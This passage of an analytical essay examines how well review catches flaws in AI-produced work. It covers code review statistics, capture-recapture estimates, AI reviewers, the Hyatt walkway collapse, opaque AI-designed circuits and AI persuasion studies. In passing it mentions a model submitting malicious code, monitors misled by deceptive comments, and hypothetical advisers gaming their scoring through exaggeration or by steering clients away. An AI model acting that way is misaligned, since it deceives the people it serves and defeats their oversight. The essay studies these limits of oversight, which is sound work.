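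In another experiment, developers reviewed code that did not check external data before using it. They found the flaw more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. Many who had missed it found it once the researchers warned them that it was there, but 60 participants still could not. A warning helps reviewers who were not looking for the flaw, but not those who cannot recognise it. Knowing that the code came from a stranger may have helped the maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's malicious code.

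A checklist gives reviewers the same warnings in every review. Studies of formal inspections have generally found checklists useful, but it is less clear how much they help reviewers find security flaws in today's lighter and faster reviews. A reviewer whose checklist included the question "Will any stored date overflow?" would probably find the fault in version A, but somebody must have seen that kind of failure before to put the question on the list.

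Reviews of bigger changes also produce a smaller proportion of useful comments, according to large studies cited by Yang, He and colleagues (2026) in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. Developers at Lucent generally kept to a limit of 300 lines in up to two hours, though the experiment did not test whether this was the best speed. At 150 lines an hour, one person would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years, to read the million lines of the Bun port.

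### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose that one reviewer finds 60% of the defects in a program and another finds 50%. If they work independently, meaning that a defect the first reviewer misses is no harder than average for the second, the share that escapes both is:

(1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

So 20% of the defects remain. A third independent reviewer who finds half would reduce this to 10%.

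In practice nobody knows these percentages in advance, but the overlap between two reviewers' lists gives a way to estimate them. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. For example, suppose that the first reviewer finds 20 defects, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that the second finds about half of all defects. If 15 is half, the total is about 30:

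estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them, the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so about five remain unseen.

This estimate also depends on the reviewers finding defects independently. Suppose the program has ten more defects that neither reviewer could recognise. Their two lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be five unseen defects, but the true number would be 15.

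Reviewers do not need to be completely blind to a defect for this problem to arise. It is enough that the same defects are hard for both of them. Imagine a program with 50 easy defects, each of which either reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has only a 10% chance of finding. On average, the results would be:

| | Easy defects | Hard defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
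| First reviewer finds | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Second reviewer finds | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Both find | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Neither finds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 defects. The reviewers have found 59 different defects, so the estimate implies that about two are left, when there are actually 41. Two reviewers who agree closely may have found nearly everything, or they may be good at finding the same things, and no one can tell which from their lists alone.

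The estimate can also be too high when one reviewer specialises in memory errors and the other in user interfaces, so that their lists overlap very little. Porter and colleagues considered capture-recapture for their experiment but rejected it because their reviewers often found completely different defects, which makes the formula divide by zero.

### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company after its developers adopted AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

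The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate of the increase due to AI use is smaller, at 1.46 times. By the end of this period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

The number of people reviewing grew much more slowly than the number of changes, and the company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers.

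| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the company's total number of pull requests also grew, reaching 3.1 times its early-2025 level by April 2026. If 89% had a human review in early 2025, 11 of every 100 did not. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many as before.

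But the usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers also did not become more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code.

One explanation is that quality held up, perhaps because the AI tools wrote good code or the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. But the revert rate would rise only slightly if quality declined. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious defect, and that a human review with comments catches 60% of defects while nothing else catches any (these figures are invented). When 39% of pull requests receive such a review, about 77 defects get through. When only 21% do, about 87 get through. If one in ten of these leads to a revert, the revert rate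 rises from 0.77% to 0.87%. That difference would be hidden if developers became slightly more likely to fix faulty code instead of reverting it.

A revert also requires somebody to notice the defect and trace it to a particular change. Nobody would revert version A of the invoice program until its dates overflowed three years later. He and colleagues similarly warn that these measures cover a short period and miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

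The researchers also estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes might address old bugs that nobody previously had time for, or new bugs in AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no records from the company's bug tracker.

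The review figures are direct evidence that human review declined. The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about quality, and He and colleagues use it only to argue against a sudden drop in quality. Even if the quality of each change stayed the same, about three times as many defects would get through with three times as many changes, and those defects can accumulate in a shared system.

The pattern elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. But this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines of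 code have also declined. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. It also finds that contributors who owned little of the existing code got these requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members.

On the other hand, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those from humans, though people merged them faster. He et al. also found that AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other pull requests that month. Review could still have declined overall, because a comparison within a single month shows how reviewers divide their attention, but not whether they have less of it for all pull requests.

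### Whether reviewers trust AI-written code

Reviewers might look harder at code when they know that an AI system wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool for some participants and left the same passages unlabelled for others. Any difference therefore came from what the reviewers believed about the code.

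Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, the researchers' measure of thoroughness, did not change. Most participants (20 of 32) said they judged both kinds of code by the same criteria. Fourteen used the prompt shown with the label to guide their review, sometimes checking the code against it as a requirement. That could help them notice code that does not do what someone asked for, but it would not reveal a fault in the request.

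The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the experiment does not show whether the extra time helped. It might have, since an earlier eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Another study they cite found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the change. That would work poorly when the tests are weak, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that AI-written tests often look adequate but detect fewer faults than human-written ones.

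### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues built a test from 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. People had caught half of them during the original review and the other half only after the code was merged. The researchers gave each AI reviewer the original change without telling it that the change contained a bug. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

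The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. People and AI systems therefore tend to miss some of the same bugs, which makes capture-recapture underestimate the total. The human reviewers found 500 bugs, the AI reviewer found 719, and both found 398, so capture-recapture would estimate a total of 500 × 719 / 398, or about 903. Together they found 821 different bugs, so the estimate implies that they missed about 82. They actually missed at least 179, a count that includes only the bugs somebody eventually discovered.

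Still, adding an AI reviewer raised the share of bugs caught from 50% to 82.1%. The 50% results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how good human reviewers are in general. But the AI reviewer caught almost two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed, which is a substantial gain.

The AI reviewers had more trouble with large, varied changes and with bugs that required understanding distant parts of the program. This probably helps explain why their scores fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more bugs were of the second kind. They mostly read the code without running it, and some believed misleading descriptions or comments that came with the change. Anthropic's transcript monitor has the same weakness.

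The test also doesn't measure false alarms. An AI reviewer that made one correct comment and four useless ones about every change would get a perfect score, but a developer would have to deal with all five. At the telecommunications company Ericsson, nine expert developers used an AI reviewer in their daily work for 15 days. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that four of them thought it saved time. Two said that some of its reviews were factually wrong, and three said that it focused on irrelevant parts of the code. Models have improved since then, but *Vibe Coding* still concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at telling which of its findings are real. It cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl. By February 2026, his project had fixed more than a hundred problems that AI tools had found, but he said that the tools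 still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

An AI review may also change how human reviewers work. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without one. Those who had an AI review considered most of its findings valid and reported more minor issues. But they found no additional serious issues, saved no time and felt no more confident in their reviews. They tended to concentrate on the places the AI had pointed out instead of searching the rest of the code.

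This matters for the 82.1% figure because the human reviewers in that test hadn't seen the AI reviewer's comments. If they had seen the comments first, they might have missed some of the bugs they found. Teams could avoid this by having people read the code before the AI's comments, but developers may not like that arrangement. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that gave an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. The developers generally preferred to start with the AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

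A useful AI reviewer also doesn't necessarily speed up the work. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company trial in which 68.8% of the developers surveyed saw a minor improvement in code quality, but pull requests took longer to close overall. Developers may have been spending the extra time fixing problems the tool had found, which would make the delay partly a benefit. Some developers also worried that the tool missed critical issues that a person would have caught.

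Many teams now have AI systems write code as well as review it. Developers surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried that an AI reviewer might let through errors that another AI had introduced. The risk is greatest when both are copies of the same model, since they are likely to overlook the same errors. For the same reason, using several copies as reviewers could give false reassurance. If two copies each report the same 15 defects, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 15 × 15 / 15 = 15, which implies that none remain, however many defects the program really has.

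## Engineering designs that pass review before use

Structural engineers have long checked each other's designs, and Drexler relies on this practice in section 26 of *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that even superintelligent systems could safely design things for people, because design splits into bounded tasks and people can choose among the results.

In his outline, a client describes what they want to one system in words and sketches, and another system turns the description into technical specifications. A design system then repeatedly proposes candidates, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Designs that pass screening and comparison with competing designs may go into use, and experience with them informs later designs. None of these systems is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world.

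Such a system might still oversell its designs, and in section 25 Drexler suggests how to remove the incentive. Suppose a bridge would be worth 10 units to a town, and the town has a 50% chance of building it after an honest description and a 90% chance after an exaggerated one. An adviser scored on what actually happens expects 5 units from honesty and 9 from exaggeration. Drexler would instead score the advice by how well things turn out if the town follows it, which is 10 units either way, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. But this doesn't help if the adviser is honestly mistaken about the bridge, and Drexler accepts that competition for customers may favour appealing advice over good advice.

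He considers human oversight a valuable part of design because the aim is to give people what they want. But he writes that it "is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because what people think they want can turn out badly. He therefore adds thorough reporting of possible failures before a design is used, and monitoring afterwards.

Drexler points out that human engineers already organise design in much the same way. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, bases the control of very capable AI on the delegation, accountability and review used in human institutions. The record of human engineering is therefore reasonable evidence of what review can miss.

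### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The hotel had been open for about a year. The Missouri Court of Appeals put the number of deaths at 114 in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). The National Bureau of Standards' official report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), gives 113.

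The walkways were on the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other, and hung from the roof on steel rods. Each rod passed through the end of a steel beam that ran across the walkway, and a nut and washer underneath held the beam up. The connection between beam and rod failed.

Let P be the load that one walkway puts on each of its connections. The original design used one continuous rod from the roof down through both beams:

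1. The nut under the second-floor beam transfers P to the rod.
2. The nut under the fourth-floor beam transfers another P to the same rod.
3. Above the fourth floor the rod carries 2P, but each nut holds up only P.

The steel fabricator's drawings replaced this rod with two. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The other, four inches to the side, ran from the fourth-floor beam down to the second-floor beam:

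1. The nut under the second-floor beam transfers P to the lower rod.
2. The lower rod now hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so that beam has to carry this P as well as its own.
3. The nut under the fourth-floor beam, at the upper rod, holds up 2P.

It is as if two people had been hanging from the same rope, and the lower one let go and grabbed the upper one's ankles. The rope carries the same weight, but the upper person must grip twice as hard. The walkways' total weight did not change either, and the upper and lower rods still carried 2P and P, so a reviewer could have checked all of these loads and found nothing wrong.

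The investigators built and tested replicas of the connection to measure how much load it could hold. The figures below are in kips (one kip is a thousand pounds of force).

| Fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Capacity expected under the building code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Estimated actual capacity | 20.5 | 18.6 |

The expected capacity is the design load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.67. The original connection had only about 60% of that capacity, so the design was defective before the fabricator changed it. But the original connection would have survived that evening. The National Bureau of Standards estimates that the second-floor connections, which still carried only one walkway, each held no more than about 11.5 kips.

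With two rods, the most heavily loaded connection was carrying about 21.4 kips. The walkways' own weight accounted for 18.9 kips, and the people on them, probably no more than 63, added 2.5. The investigators estimated that connection's capacity at 18.2 kips, with a 95% range of 16.3 to 20.2. It may have had no margin even when the walkways were empty, yet it held for about a year. When one connection gave way, the others could not carry the extra load.

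This is a difficult case for Drexler's monitoring. PyPI could quarantine a bad package after the first reports, but a walkway may show no clear sign of a flaw until it falls.

### Who approved the change

The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, but none of their reviews included the critical calculation.

Daniel Duncan, the engineer in charge of the structural work, approved the two-rod connection and assured the architects that it was safe. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld a finding that he had done no tests or calculations to establish this. His superior, Jack Gillum, had put his professional seal on the structural drawings without reviewing the relevant one or making sure somebody else had. Rechtien (2014), in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, explains that a technician checked only the sizes and materials in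 the fabricator's drawings. The engineering firm's policy required more than this for a connection whose failure could bring down the structure.

Part of the trouble was that each side thought the other had designed the connection. Duncan testified that he had meant the fabricator to do it. But his final drawings left out the loads shown on his preliminary sketches, and the fabricator took the connection in the final drawings to be finished. The mayor's office could not obtain the original design calculations when federal investigators asked for them.

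There were other chances to find the fault. City officials reviewed the walkways' fire resistance, and as a result the builders encased the steel in gypsum board, which added to the load and made up about 13% of a typical span's weight. In August 1979, an inspection agency noted that the hanging walkways were hard to reach and that nobody had checked their bolted connections with a calibrated wrench. In October, the architect's log mentioned a report that workers were refusing to go on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by inspectors examining the connections. The architect also specifically asked for a review of the atrium design, but Gillum did not carry it out.

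The investigators found no sign that poor materials or workmanship played a significant part. The builders had generally followed the fabricator's drawings, so comparing the finished walkways with those drawings would have shown very few differences.

### How well engineers catch errors

A few researchers have tried to measure how well engineers check calculations. *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV* describes a survey in which practising structural engineers checked the wind loads on a low building, with several errors planted in the calculations. The researchers examined how the engineers' success at finding each error related to its size, its effect on the design and the time spent checking. They concluded that the existing models of checking were too simple.

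*Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) examines three kinds of checking: self-checking, detailed checks by an independent engineer, and quicker overview checks. The data on self-checking came from students reviewing their own examination answers, and the data on the other two came from surveys of practising engineers. Stewart and Melchers proposed models of how the size of an error, the time available and the checker's experience affect the result. The paper describes its data as limited and its results as preliminary, which seems right. A student reviewing an exam answer is only roughly comparable to an engineer checking a drawing, and neither survey justifies a single detection rate for the profession.

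*Error Control in Member Design* reports a simulation of errors in the design of a steel roof beam. Checks that caught between 60% and 90% of errors were the most effective at improving reliability, and two separate checks were often enough to almost eliminate failures from human error.

The Hyatt drawings had three stamps. As with code reviewers, three independent checks that each catch 60% of errors let only 6.4% through. But if everyone assumes that somebody else has done the calculation, a design can get three approvals without anyone having done it.

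A later experiment did measure a detection rate, though for a mistake in a computer model rather than in someone's calculations. Researchers asked 54 engineers to improve the performance of a mechanical system using a model of it, without telling them that the model contained a deliberate mistake. Of the 27 engineers who changed one feature of the design at a time, 14 identified the mistake when questioned afterwards, compared with one of the 27 who followed an efficient statistical plan that changed several features at once. Engineering knowledge also helped, but less than the method of exploring the design.

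A likely reason is that someone who changes one thing has an idea of what should happen next, and can be surprised. Experienced engineers similarly check results against what they expect. *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (Structure magazine, 2014) describes ten quick checks drawn from interviews with 35 practising structural engineers about how they judge whether a result is reasonable. At the Hyatt, a rough sketch of which part hung from which would have been enough to show the 2P. But people have fewer expectations about a design from an automated search, because the search may change hundreds of features at once.

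### Wireless circuits that nobody can explain

In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues (2024) used deep learning to design components for high-frequency wireless chips. These chips need small metal structures to guide, split and combine signals. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes and adjust their dimensions, since they know roughly what each shape does.

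Karahan and colleagues start from the behaviour they want and have a computer search for a shape that produces it. They divide the metal layer into a grid of small squares, each either filled or empty. Even a 16 by 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. A neural network trained on simulated examples predicts how a pattern will affect signals, much faster than a physical simulation. A search algorithm uses these predictions to find a suitable pattern within minutes. The results look like random blotches. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, and that human designers still need to correct some of the system's mistakes.

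The researchers could test a pattern without understanding it. They ran the finished shapes through a full electromagnetic simulation, which calculates the fields from the laws of physics, and also had chips made and measured them. The simulation matters because the search, like the MONA overseer choosing among a thousand designs, tends to pick patterns that the network overrates. Measurement can expose errors in the simulation, such as a wrong value for a material property.

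Measurements of a few chips are good evidence that the design can work, but much weaker evidence that every chip a factory makes from it will work. If one chip in ten were faulty, all five chips in a sample would still work 59% of the time. If 1% were faulty, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty chip.

### A circuit with fewer bits

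*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose changes to programs, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. One proposal changed an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPUs, the processors on which the company trains and runs AI models. The circuit's design, written in a hardware description language, was already highly optimized, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

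Google required the change to pass its verification methods, and its chip designers confirmed that it was correct. Google then included it in the design of an upcoming TPU. The contribution was modest because other tools later in the design process had independently found the same saving, which is also some reassurance that the change was sound.

Changes of this kind suit equivalence checking. An engineer uses a solver to check whether any input could make the old and new circuits produce different outputs. If the solver proves that none could, the proof covers every input, much as CompCert's proof covers every source program.

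For example, suppose a circuit multiplies two whole numbers between 0 and 15 and stores the answer in nine bits. The largest answer is 225, which fits in eight bits, so the ninth is always zero and a designer can safely remove it. Now suppose the designer also tells the solver that the inputs will never exceed 10. The largest answer is then 100, which fits in seven bits, so the solver will approve removing the eighth bit too. If another team reuses the circuit years later to multiply 12 by 12, it will return 16 instead of 144 because the eighth bit is missing.

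The solver's proof was correct, but it depended on a limit that the second team may never have seen.

### Failures that appear after years of use

A circuit can also go wrong even if its inputs don't change. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes gave wrong answers, and that some of these faults appeared only long after installation. Equivalence checking cannot find such a fault because it compares the logic of two designs, not the physical condition of a chip. It also takes the old design as its standard. Engineers at the Hyatt would have prevented the collapse that evening by requiring the new connection to be as safe as the original, but they would still have approved a connection with 60% of the required capacity.

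Simulation can cover years of use in an afternoon if the model includes whatever eventually fails. The National Bureau of Standards' computer model of the Hyatt's third-floor walkway predicted a sideways vibration of 3.76 cycles per second, and the measured figure was 3.75. The model represented how the walkway moved, so its accuracy was no evidence that the connections were strong enough. Similarly, an antenna with an unfamiliar shape could match its predicted signals very well while a narrow strip of metal carried too much current and slowly wore out. The signal simulation would not reveal this unless somebody also checked the currents.

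Measurement on real hardware catches things that nobody put into the model, but few manufacturers can wait ten years for the answer. They often test chips at high temperatures to make them age faster. The usual formula for how much faster is:

acceleration = exp[ (E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) ]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ is the test temperature, both measured from absolute zero. k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly heat speeds up a particular kind of damage. If a chip normally runs at 55 °C, a 1,000-hour test at 125 °C represents nearly nine years of use when E is 0.7 electronvolts, but only about nine months when E is 0.3.

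The manufacturer therefore has to know what kind of damage to expect before it can interpret the test. A heat test may also reveal little about damage from vibration or damp. Even when a design performs perfectly in the laboratory, review by someone who understands it is still hard to replace. Someone who knows why a part works can ask what would make it fail, including under conditions outside the specification. For the walkways, those might include a heavier floor or a larger crowd than usual. If nobody can explain what a blotch of metal does, engineers can still check it against the known causes of wear, but they have less basis for judging whether the list is complete.

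Even reviewers who understand a design can miss damage that develops over a long service life, because they can only anticipate the kinds they know about. Understanding a design is also expensive. Rechtien notes that the Missouri court made the care required of an engineer proportional to the harm that a design could do. A phone maker can replace a bad antenna in next year's model, so it might reasonably accept a shape that it has only simulated and measured. The same shape in a car's collision radar would need far more evidence, but its designers may not know it will be used there.

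## Persuasive text whose effects outlast the conversation

A persuasive text can change what a reader believes within minutes, without the construction that a bridge or an antenna requires. The change can last long after the process that wrote the text has stopped. Since 2024, researchers have measured such changes by having people talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes and asking for their views again weeks or months later.

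### Conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's evidence over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI system.

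In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. After the conversation, 27.4% of the treated participants in the first study rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most of the treated participants still believed their theory, as Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* points out.

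When the researchers contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, the effect had hardly changed. The treated participants' belief in 15 other common conspiracy theories had also fallen, by about 3 points on average, and most of that drop remained after two months. The effect lasted even though the model's instructions set no goal for what people would believe months later.

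These figures come from the original article, whose data contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the authors told *Science* they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 reduce the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044 but still show a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team.

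### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later ran much larger experiments on ordinary political questions, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The average effect on participants' self-rated agreement with a policy was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

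Some participants instead read a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message, so the message had about 70% of the conversation's effect. But anyone can send the message to a million readers without running the model again.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Versions of the AI that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points.

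Many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a language model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other strategies. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

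The falsehoods do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the conspiracy study, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true and one as misleading. A model can evidently persuade people with accurate claims, but one pushed to make more claims may run out of good ones.

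### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. The four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten UK policies, and the median length was 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

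| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

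The AI's main advantage appears to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so this test cannot show which mattered most.

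Limiting how much the AI could write, and how fast, lowered its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and many copies of it could talk to different people at once.

In the fourth experiment, after a conversation lasting a median of ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

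### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again. A median of ten months after the conversation, 2,782 people rated their views on the political issues a second time. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. They also gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 about four and a half months later, and could no longer detect any effect on the amount donated.

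Some of the AI's effect on opinions seems to last much longer than the rest. If persuasion faded at a constant rate and 40% of it remained after one month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months. In the follow-up, about 14% remained. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models.

In the conspiracy study, the effect barely faded over two months. This may be because GPT-4 Turbo responded to each person's own evidence, whereas people who change their minds about a policy soon hear the other side again. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

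The participants were all paid volunteers, and outside a survey few people may be willing to discuss a policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes. Apart from the donations, the results rely on self-reported beliefs and intentions. Some participants might have reported a change of mind to please the researchers, though Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably argue that this is less likely to explain an effect that lasts for months. Donating was a real choice, but an easy one, because the researchers had just provided the money.

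About a third of the participants in the three political experiments did not answer the later survey. The AI and human groups returned at similar rates, which makes the comparison between them more trustworthy. A single conversation also may not represent ordinary use well, because many people talk to chatbots every week and repeated conversations might renew an effect before it fades.

### Advice that people will follow

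In these experiments, the researchers chose the position the AI argued for, whereas an AI adviser also chooses what to recommend. Section 25 of *Reframing Superintelligence* considers how designers should score such an adviser. Drexler starts from what Bostrom calls an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Like BoMAI, an oracle affects the world through the people who act on its answers.

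Drexler's two objectives are the ones from the earlier example of the bridge. If advice that nobody follows has no effect, they are:

results objective = chance that the client follows the advice × benefit if they do

conditional objective = benefit if the client follows the advice

Besides differing over exaggeration, the two can lead to different recommendations. Suppose a client wants to lower their blood pressure, and the adviser can make one of four offers (the figures are invented):

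| Offer | Benefit if followed | Chance of being followed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exercise programme, described honestly | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| The same programme, with exaggerated warnings | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |
| Easy exercise programme, described honestly | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Herbal tea that does nothing | 0 | 90% | 0 |

If the adviser has to be honest, the results objective favours the easy programme and the conditional objective favours the hard one. If the adviser can exaggerate, the results objective favours the hard programme with false warnings. The conditional objective scores the hard programme at 12 with or without the false warnings, so exaggerating doesn't lower the adviser's score. Drexler claims only that this objective is neutral about manipulation. The designers would still need to penalize false warnings to ensure an honest description.

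The conditional objective also does not account for the four out of five clients who will not follow the hard programme if the adviser describes it honestly. Drexler suggests that the adviser present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and let the client choose. An option would be worth presenting unless some alternative were at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The tea would fail this test, because doing nothing is cheaper and works just as well.

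Designers could also mismeasure the conditional objective. Suppose that the hard programme gives fit clients a benefit of 20 and frail clients a benefit of 4, and that half of the clients are frail, so the average benefit is 12. If the designers scored the adviser on the average improvement among clients who actually followed its advice, it could raise its score to 20 by wording the advice so that frail clients ignored it. To prevent this, the designers would need to estimate how much every client would benefit from following the advice, including those who did not follow it.

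Competition for customers could undermine even a correct objective. In this example, competition would favour the tea because it is the option clients are most willing to accept. Drexler writes that "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful", and compares such advice to false news stories that attract the most attention.

The 2025 political experiments included a small test of optimizing for acceptance. The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion the most, and used that reply at each turn. With open models, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by a modest 2.2 percentage points. The method also made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and a competitor would not need much money to use it.

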